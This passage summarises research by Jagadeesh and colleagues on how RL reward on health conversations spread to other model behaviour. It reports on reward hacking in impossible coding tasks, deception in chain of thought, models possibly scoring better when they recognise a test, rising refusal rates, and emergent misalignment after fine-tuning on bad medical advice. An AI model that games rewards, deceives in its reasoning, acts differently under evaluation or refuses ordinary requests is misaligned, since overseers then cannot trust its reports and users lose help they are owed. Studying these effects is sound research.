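The conversations had no significant effect when the reward favored general helpfulness, so the improvement depended on what training rewarded, not on the topics alone. Training on health conversations also changed how the model behaved when writing code. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40%. Its score for avoiding deception in its chain of thought rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. A smaller gain on a general misalignment test could have been due to chance.

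Some of the improvement may reflect greater caution. In the main run, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did at least as well as the baseline on science, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

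Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use of OpenAI's models, so gains on them are less likely to depend on the model recognizing a test. The model beat the baseline on 14 of the 16, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. Its average gain on the other 37 tests, calculated from the overall figures, was about 11.5 points. The two groups cover different behaviors, which may fully explain the gap, but the model may also have improved more where it recognized a test.

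These runs show that changing the reward on 5% of the data can shift behavior across many unrelated situations. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's dispositions survive RL regardless of what it rewards. But because all of the runs used RL, they can't show how far standard RL moves a model from its base.

The transfer from health to coding fits the persona selection model, since an honest doctor and an honest programmer share a trait. It also fits Marks and colleagues' impression that personas were no less predictive of behavior after post-training grew in 2025. But a single good or bad character can't explain everything. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of about 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but low enough that a model could easily improve in one respect and not another.

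Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training with a prompt that told the models to give poor medical guidance. The baseline's average score on health tests fell from 39.5% to 14.4%, while the trained model's fell from 45.5% to about 34%. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance, so the training had not just made the trained model ignore instructions about its role.

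In another test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which often causes emergent misalignment. Scores on a set of alignment questions fell by 46 points for a model that had not been through this RL and by 7 points for the model trained on beneficial traits. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of RL in general. They acknowledge that large amounts of RL might entrench some dispositions regardless of what it rewards. If so, heavily trained models could be harder to corrupt than the chat assistants that lost their refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning, but a bad disposition that RL had reinforced could also be harder to remove.
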